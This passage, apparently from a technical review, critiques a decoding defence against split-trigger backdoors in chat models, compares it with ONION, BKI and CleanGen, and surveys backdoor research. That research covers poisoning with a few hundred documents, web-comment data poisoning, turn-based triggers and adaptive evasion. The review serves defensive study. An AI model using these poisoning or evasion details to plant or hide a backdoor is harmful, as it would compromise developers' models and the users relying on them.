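The answer depends on when the refusal becomes visible inside the model, and the PoisonShare paper has no layer-by-layer measurements of this. The closest evidence comes from *When Backdoors Speak* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2024). They gave Llama-3-8B a backdoor that made it call negative film reviews positive, then used a trained version of the early-stopping trick to read predictions from each layer. The predicted label emerged fairly early on clean reviews but only in the last few layers on reviews with the trigger. If refusals behave the same way, the layer that differs most from the last one will tend to lack the refusal, and subtracting it should backfire. But this backdoor changed a single label word in response to a single message, so the result may not carry over to a refusal that depends on two messages.

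Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that components in the early layers mattered most for the backdoors they studied. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ge and colleagues, because a model could detect the trigger in early layers but let it determine the output word only in the layers near the end.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when a prompt contained wrong worked examples, predictions from earlier layers were often more robust to them than the final predictions. This gives some support to Tong and colleagues' conjecture that an intermediate layer can be cleaner, but again it is a reason to use that layer's predictions rather than subtract them.

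Even so, DCD greatly reduced the malicious refusals in most of the experiments, so the theory above must be missing something. One clue comes from the DoLa results. Chuang and colleagues tested models on questions for which the prompt allowed the answer "I have no comment". The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave this answer 38.1% of the time. Ordinary contrastive decoding, with the 7-billion model as the amateur, raised the figure to 62.7%, and Chuang and colleagues suspect this is because the larger model follows the prompt's instructions better. This is the layer 26 case with real models, since the amateur was less likely to give the stock answer and subtracting it made that answer more common.

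DoLa, however, lowered the figure to 8.2%, and also lowered it for the other three model sizes. Contrasting layers can therefore reduce stock refusals in models without a backdoor, although DoLa also penalises repeated words, which may explain part of the drop. Perhaps a stock sentence is already likely in the earlier layers, as in the layer 30 case. If so, DCD works partly because the malicious reply is a stock refusal, and there is less reason to expect it to work against disinformation. DCD might also suppress refusals that the developer wants, such as those to dangerous requests, but Tong and colleagues didn't test this.

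The improvement may also have little to do with the contrast between layers. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, re-examined contrastive methods meant to stop image-reading models from describing objects that aren't there. Much of the gain on one benchmark came from a general shift towards answering "yes", and from a candidate rule that made random sampling almost the same as always choosing the most likely token. A useful control for DCD would be to subtract a randomly chosen layer, or simply to make the refusal's opening words less likely. Measuring the refusal's probability in each of the last eight layers would be a more direct test.

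### The printed formula doesn't fade

Tong and colleagues write the corrected probabilities as $\text{softmax}(F)$, where

$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)\,E(t)}$$

for tokens in a candidate set $V$ and $F(x) = -\infty$ for all others. $E(t)$ is an exponential decay with rate 1, so $E(t) = e^{-t}$. They don't specify whether the first token has $t=0$ or $t=1$.

The logarithm splits into three parts:

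$$F(x) = \log q_N(x) - \log q_M(x) - \log E(t).$$

The last part adds the same amount to every token's score. At $t=5$ it adds 5, which multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^5$, so the factor cancels. $E(t)$ therefore affects only the candidate set, and the hundredth generated token gets the same full-strength correction as the first.

A formula that fades as Tong and colleagues describe would be

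$$F(x) = \log q_N(x) - E(t)\log q_M(x).$$

As $E(t)$ approaches 0, the earlier layer stops affecting the result, which becomes the model's ordinary prediction. If layer 30 and the last layer gave the same probabilities at every position, the helpful token would have a probability of 0.67 at $t=0$, 0.50 at $t=1$, 0.44 at $t=2$ and 0.41 at $t=3$, close to the uncorrected 0.40. With a decay rate of 1, the defence could change the course of the reply only during the first three or four tokens.

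### The candidate rule keeps the suspect tokens

The candidate set has a similar problem. Tong and colleagues say that they reverse the rule of Li and colleagues. They reason that a token with higher confidence than the earlier layer is likely to contain a shortcut that the later layers have added, so one would expect their method to penalise or remove such tokens. The printed set is

$$V = \{x : q_N(x) \ge E(t)\cdot \max_w q_M(w)\},$$

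which keeps exactly the tokens with high confidence in the last layer and removes the rest. The original rule also keeps the likely tokens, so nothing has been reversed except the layer that sets the threshold.

Suppose the last layer gives the refusal a probability of 0.99 and the helpful opener 0.01, and the earlier layer's most probable token has a probability of 0.5. At $E(t)=1$ the threshold is 0.5. Only the refusal passes, so softmax gives it a probability of 1 regardless of the subtraction. At $E(t)=e^{-1}$ the threshold is about 0.18 and the outcome is the same.

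The set can also be empty. In the layer 30 example at $E(t)=1$, the threshold is 0.75 and neither opener reaches it. Every token then has a score of $-\infty$, and the softmax is undefined. Li and colleagues' rule can't fail this way, because the expert's most probable token always passes a threshold based on its own probability.

Later in the reply the threshold becomes far too low. By $t=20$ it is at most 2 in a billion, which would admit a token as unlikely as "NetMessage" in Li and colleagues' example. Since the subtraction is still at full strength, the software would be prone to choosing nonsense in the part of the reply where the decay was supposed to restore normal writing.

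In the experiments, clean answers became only slightly worse under DCD, so the researchers probably ran something other than the printed formula. The same formulas appear in the July version, and Tong and colleagues later revised the text around them without correcting them. They name a code repository and say that part of the code comes from DoLa, which uses Li and colleagues' original candidate rule. They may have kept that rule, or applied the subtraction only to the suspect tokens. Readers can't tell from the paper alone which version produced the results, and a developer who implements the formula as printed shouldn't expect to reproduce them.

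### What an operator needs to run it

DCD requires access to the model's internal layers. A company that hosts its own copy of Llama or Mistral has that access, but a customer who receives only finished text from an online service doesn't. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger, retrain the model or find a second model. Because the operator doesn't know which conversations contain a trigger, DCD has to run on all of them, and any loss of quality affects every user.

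The extra computation is modest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that ordinary contrastive decoding doubles the computation because two models have to run. The increase is smaller when the amateur is tiny, as in Li and colleagues' pairing of a 13-billion-parameter model with a 125-million-parameter one. Tong and colleagues say that the intermediate layers come "with no extra overhead". The model does compute these layers anyway, but the software must still apply the output projection to each candidate layer. Chuang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1% to 8% for DoLa. The slowdown may be larger for DCD on Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is four times the size of the original LLaMA's. In either case, the total extra computation grows in proportion to the length of the reply.

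Later surveys disagree about what kind of defence this is. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists DCD as a "black-box" defence for the "pre-training" phase, although it needs access to the model's inner layers and runs only after training. In *Rethinking Reasoning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) correctly describe it as a method that runs while the model is in use and requires access to its internal states. They also repeat the explanation that intermediate layers are more reliable than the final ones, but note elsewhere that predictions for poisoned inputs often emerge only in the final layers. Together, these statements imply that subtracting an intermediate layer should strengthen the backdoor. Hu and colleagues don't discuss this conflict, and neither survey examines the formula.

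## How the defences performed, and what chat systems need to check

The PoisonShare experiments compared DCD with two older filters, ONION and BKI, which try to delete the trigger before the chat model reads it. Both examine one word at a time, which is a weakness when the trigger is split across two messages.

### Filters that examine one word at a time

ONION relies on the fact that a nonsense word makes a text harder to predict. GPT-2, a small language model, computes the text's perplexity,

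$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of tokens and a low value means a predictable text. ONION then deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls. Suppose "How do I zqv bake bread?" has a perplexity of 900, and deleting "zqv" brings it down to 60. The nonsense word then gets a suspicion score of 840. Deleting "bake" leaves the nonsense in place, so the perplexity hardly falls and "bake" gets a score near zero. ONION removes the words with the highest scores. How many to remove is a compromise, because a strict filter also deletes unusual words that the user meant. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that write hardware code, the researchers ran one version of ONION that removed only the most suspicious token and another that removed five.

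Backdoor keyword identification (BKI) measures how much each word changes the numbers in the suspect model's last hidden layer, and removes words with an unusually large effect. This makes sense for a one-word trigger, which changes the whole reply. According to Tong and colleagues, BKI fails against PoisonShare because neither part of the trigger has much effect alone.

The simple scoring model from earlier suggests that this explanation works only if BKI examined each message separately. The score starts at −3, each trigger part adds 2, and the chat model refuses if the total is above zero. A message with only the first part scores −1, and the same message without it scores −3. The chat model answers normally either way, so BKI probably wouldn't remove the word. But if both parts are in the conversation, deleting one lowers the score from 1 to −1 and turns a refusal into an answer, which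 BKI should detect. Tong and colleagues adapted BKI to conversations with several turns, but they don't specify how much of the conversation was included in the model's input during the deletions. A version that kept the other messages in place might do much better.

### The cost is linear, but the search for a trigger is not

By Tong and colleagues' own count, the number of model runs that ONION and BKI need grows in proportion to the length of the input, although their abstract describes the two filters as "scaling exponentially with the input sequence length". For $N$ training conversations with an average of $U$ user messages and $M$ tokens per message, the filters need $O(N \cdot U \cdot M)$ model runs, or about one per token. With 100,000 conversations, three messages each and 50 tokens per message, that is 15 million runs, and doubling the length of the messages doubles the number.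 Each run also has to read a longer text, so the total work may grow with the square of the length, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

Tong and colleagues report that filtering the training data took about six times as long as fine-tuning, and elsewhere that it took around 80 hours. The two figures don't fit together well, since fine-tuning took four and eight hours. The researchers considered filtering the training data infeasible and ran the filters only on the test conversations, so their results don't show how well the filters would clean a training set. But 80 hours of computation, done once, is not much for a company about to release a model, and they concede that a defender with more resources could do it.

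The search for an unknown trigger grows quickly with the number of parts. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a tester who suspects a one-token trigger has that many candidates. One token in each of two messages gives $32{,}000^2$ ordered pairs, or about a billion. At 1,000 test conversations per second, the first search takes 32 seconds and the second takes 12 days. A tester can't easily find one part and then look for the other, because a well-trained backdoor doesn't react to half a trigger. This would be easier on the Llama model with rare tokens at 5%, which often refused after only half the trigger.

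### DCD usually beats ONION, but not on the easy triggers

The table gives the attack success rate without a defence, with ONION and with DCD.

| Trigger | Poison rate | Mistral: none | Mistral: ONION | Mistral: DCD | Llama: none | Llama: ONION | Llama: DCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare tokens | 5% | 99.05 | 1.73 | 14.37 | 74.98 | 70.82 | 17.06 |
| Rare tokens | 10% | 96.36 | 1.39 | 10.30 | 89.00 | 25.28 | 10.65 |
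| Rare tokens | 20% | 99.22 | 1.65 | 29.61 | 99.74 | 6.75 | 12.64 |
| Names | 5% | 97.58 | 54.55 | 12.47 | 62.86 | 54.55 | 5.37 |
| Names | 10% | 95.67 | 55.24 | 18.27 | 72.21 | 46.06 | 7.36 |
| Names | 20% | 85.11 | 49.78 | 31.52 | 89.70 | 51.34 | 2.94 |
| Machine-searched | 5% | 93.94 | 11.77 | 0.35 | 64.76 | 31.08 | 13.16 |
| Machine-searched | 10% | 99.65 | 1.65 | 2.51 | 85.19 | 26.75 | 11.34 |
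| Machine-searched | 20% | 79.48 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 83.20 | 27.62 | 19.13 |

BKI is not in the table because it had almost no effect. The average ASR over the 18 settings is 87.4% with BKI and 87.1% with no defence.

DCD leaves a lower ASR than ONION in 12 of the 18 settings and a higher one in the other six. With DCD, the ASR ranges from 0.35% to 31.52% and is 20% or less in 16 settings. Much of DCD's advantage comes from triggers that are names. GPT-2 scores names like ordinary text, so ONION leaves an average ASR of 52% on them, compared with 13% for DCD. On Mistral with rare tokens, ONION is clearly better at every poison rate, for example leaving 1.73% against DCD's 14.37%. In two of the other settings where ONION does better, the difference is tiny. One is 0.35% for DCD against zero for ONION, which would be four conversations if the test set has 1,155, as the percentages suggest.

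ONION doesn't use the chat model, so it should delete much the same words for Mistral and Llama. On Mistral with rare tokens at 5%, it evidently removed at least one part of the trigger nearly every time. Llama should then have refused about 38% of the time, its rate when only half of the trigger is present, but it refused 70.82% of the time. Tong and colleagues don't discuss this discrepancy.

In the same row, the undefended Llama model refused 35.53% of conversations that had no trigger, so a filter that deleted every trigger would still leave an ASR of about 36%. DCD lowered the ASR to 17.06%. In three other Llama settings, DCD also brought refusals on triggered conversations below the undefended model's rate on clean ones. This suggests that DCD suppresses the refusal sentence whether or not a trigger caused it.

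### What the numbers leave open

The attack success rate counts replies that resemble the refusal. If it falls from 99.05% to 14.37%, most replies no longer resemble the refusal, but they still may not answer the question. Tong and colleagues ran MT-Bench, which grades answers, only on clean conversations. Running it with the trigger inserted would have shown whether users get useful answers again.

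Chen and colleagues describe the loss of quality on clean conversations as slight. They report that Llama with DCD trails Mistral by "less than 1 point out of 10", both at a 20% poison rate. This compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the defence's effect on quality.

In the critique discussed earlier, Yin and colleagues also compared contrastive decoding in image-reading models with deliberately crude methods. Their task was different, so their results don't prove anything about DCD. But Tong and colleagues didn't compare DCD with crude methods, and the refusal rates on Llama suggest that a crude penalty on one stock sentence might achieve much of DCD's effect.

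The experiments also use only one malicious reply, and they don't test an attacker who knows about the defence and delays the harmful part of the reply until the correction has faded. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found problems across the field, including a lack of tests against adaptive attackers, weak threat models and triggers that never vary. It also found that defences that did well on toy benchmarks often did not do well on realistic ones.

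### Asking a second model

CleanGen, a defence by Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, also acts while the model writes, but it compares the suspect model with a separate reference model instead of an earlier layer. For each token $x_t$ that the suspect model proposes, it computes

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

If $s_t$ is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice. For example, if the suspect model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gives it 0.02, the score is 0.99/0.02 = 49.5 and CleanGen replaces the word. Because no probability exceeds 1, the score can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.05 or less, so CleanGen keeps most ordinary words.

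DCD computes a similar ratio, but CleanGen's should identify backdoored output more reliably because its reference model hasn't learned the backdoor. CleanGen can still work if the reference model has a different attacker's backdoor. In the experiments, the reference model was a base model fine-tuned on 2,000 conversations, 1,800 of them from UltraChat. Tong and colleagues also took the data they poisoned from UltraChat, so a developer who trained both models on the same compromised copy could give them the same backdoor.

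CleanGen reduced the ASR of the two-turn topic backdoor on Vicuna-7B from 65% to 2%. When the model was further fine-tuned on clean data instead, the ASR was 76%. Combining fine-tuning with pruning (deleting some of the model's weights) also reduced the ASR to 2%, but it lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 4.70, while CleanGen kept it at 6.30. CleanGen increased generation time by an average of 30% across five attacks.

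Other researchers got weaker results with CleanGen. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026; Chen Chen, not Muhao Chen) tested it on the same kind of topic backdoor. It left an ASR of 9% on Llama-2 but 52% on the smaller GPT2-XL. Their own method, which merges the suspect model's weights with those of a cleanly trained one and adds dictionary definitions to the prompt, left 8% and 9.5% respectively. This comparison calls for a little caution, because they wrongly describe CleanGen as a technique that generates clean samples resembling the poisoned data. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), CleanGen reduced the average ASR of four other attacks on Llama-2 from 82% to 39%.

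CleanGen also doubles the memory requirement because it keeps two models loaded, as *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) reports that CleanGen lowers accuracy and slows generation on question answering.

None of these comparisons includes DCD, although *Lethe* covers eight rival defences. The surveys that describe DCD don't measure it, and CleanGen's developers didn't test against PoisonShare. More than two years after the preprint, there seems to be no independent measurement of how well DCD works.

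### User messages are not the only place to look

The backdoor in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) would get past any filter that reads only what the user writes, because the model misbehaves once the conversation reaches a certain turn, whatever the messages contain. The attack success rate averaged 98.10% over four models and stayed at 95% or more when the ONION defence was used. The models behaved normally for the first eight replies, so a tester who always stops after five would miss the backdoor. In one version, the malicious behaviour was a shorter and less informative answer. GPT-4 scored these answers about two to three points lower out of ten than an unpoisoned model's, and users could easily mistake them for ordinary bad answers.

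Zhang and colleagues studied a backdoor that reacts to the assistant's own earlier words. When those words triggered it, the models complied with harmful requests 84% to 100% of the time. ONION and translating user messages into another language and back both had little effect. Neither study tested DCD.

A monitor therefore needs the whole transcript, including the assistant's replies and the number of turns. It should also judge the new reply directly, since an answer can be harmful whatever triggered it. If the model refuses a harmless question, the operator can repeat the question without the earlier messages. If the model then answers, something in the history caused the refusal. This check takes one extra reply instead of one model run per word. It should work well against PoisonShare on Mistral, where half a trigger caused refusals at most 11% of the time, but it fails for requests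 such as "make it shorter" that depend on the history. Tong and colleagues didn't test anything like it.

### How much poison is enough?

At the lowest poison rate in the PoisonShare experiments, about 5,000 conversations contained the full trigger. Later work suggests that an attacker may need far fewer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

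If the same is true of split triggers, a poison rate of 5% is a poor measure of how hard the attack is. We can't tell from Tong and colleagues' experiments whether it is true, because they varied the rate but kept the dataset the same size.

A backdoor planted during a model's original training can also survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the original training text so that a model would run a malicious command even after clean training as an agent. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, which a filter for strange words would probably miss. The largest model still ran the command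 in some cases when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens. That is not much more than the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues.

Getting poison into the data is a separate obstacle. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on web pages. Comments appeared on 3.4% of crawled pages, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting makes feasible.

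Besides using filters, developers can record who supplied each fine-tuning conversation and check samples from each supplier. They can also search for replies that recur suspiciously often. The PoisonShare data at 5% contained about 5,000 copies of one refusal sentence after harmless questions, which a simple count of repeated replies would reveal without any knowledge of the trigger. The count wouldn't catch disinformation written separately for each question. Checking the data also wouldn't catch the attack in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, which comes through compromised training software and leaves the stored conversations unchanged.

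### Scanning a model before using it

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. It can check that the file is the one the publisher uploaded, but this won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the publisher's model. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) warns that conventional provenance checks miss backdoors made by altering a model's weights directly, and that companies may deploy such models without testing how they behave.

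Backdoor scanners have improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner detected fixed-output backdoors in 36 of the 41 models that had them, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, and the scanner worked without being given the trigger or the malicious reply. It might also detect PoisonShare's refusal, which is a fixed output, but triggers that depend on context are harder to detect.

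Another method, from Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An attacker who knew how tokens were ranked could push the trigger off the top of the final ranking, though traces of it remained in the weights.

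A tester who knows one token of a two-token trigger has to try only 32,000 candidates for the other, or twice that if the order is unknown, instead of a billion pairs. A tester who knows neither could put many candidates into each conversation. With 50 tokens in the first message and 50 in the second, one conversation covers 2,500 ordered pairs, so about 410,000 conversations cover all billion. It's unclear whether a backdoor would still react to its trigger among 98 other tokens, and this search would miss names or phrases longer than one token. For those, testers need a shorter list of likely candidates, which they have to try in combination and over more than two turns.
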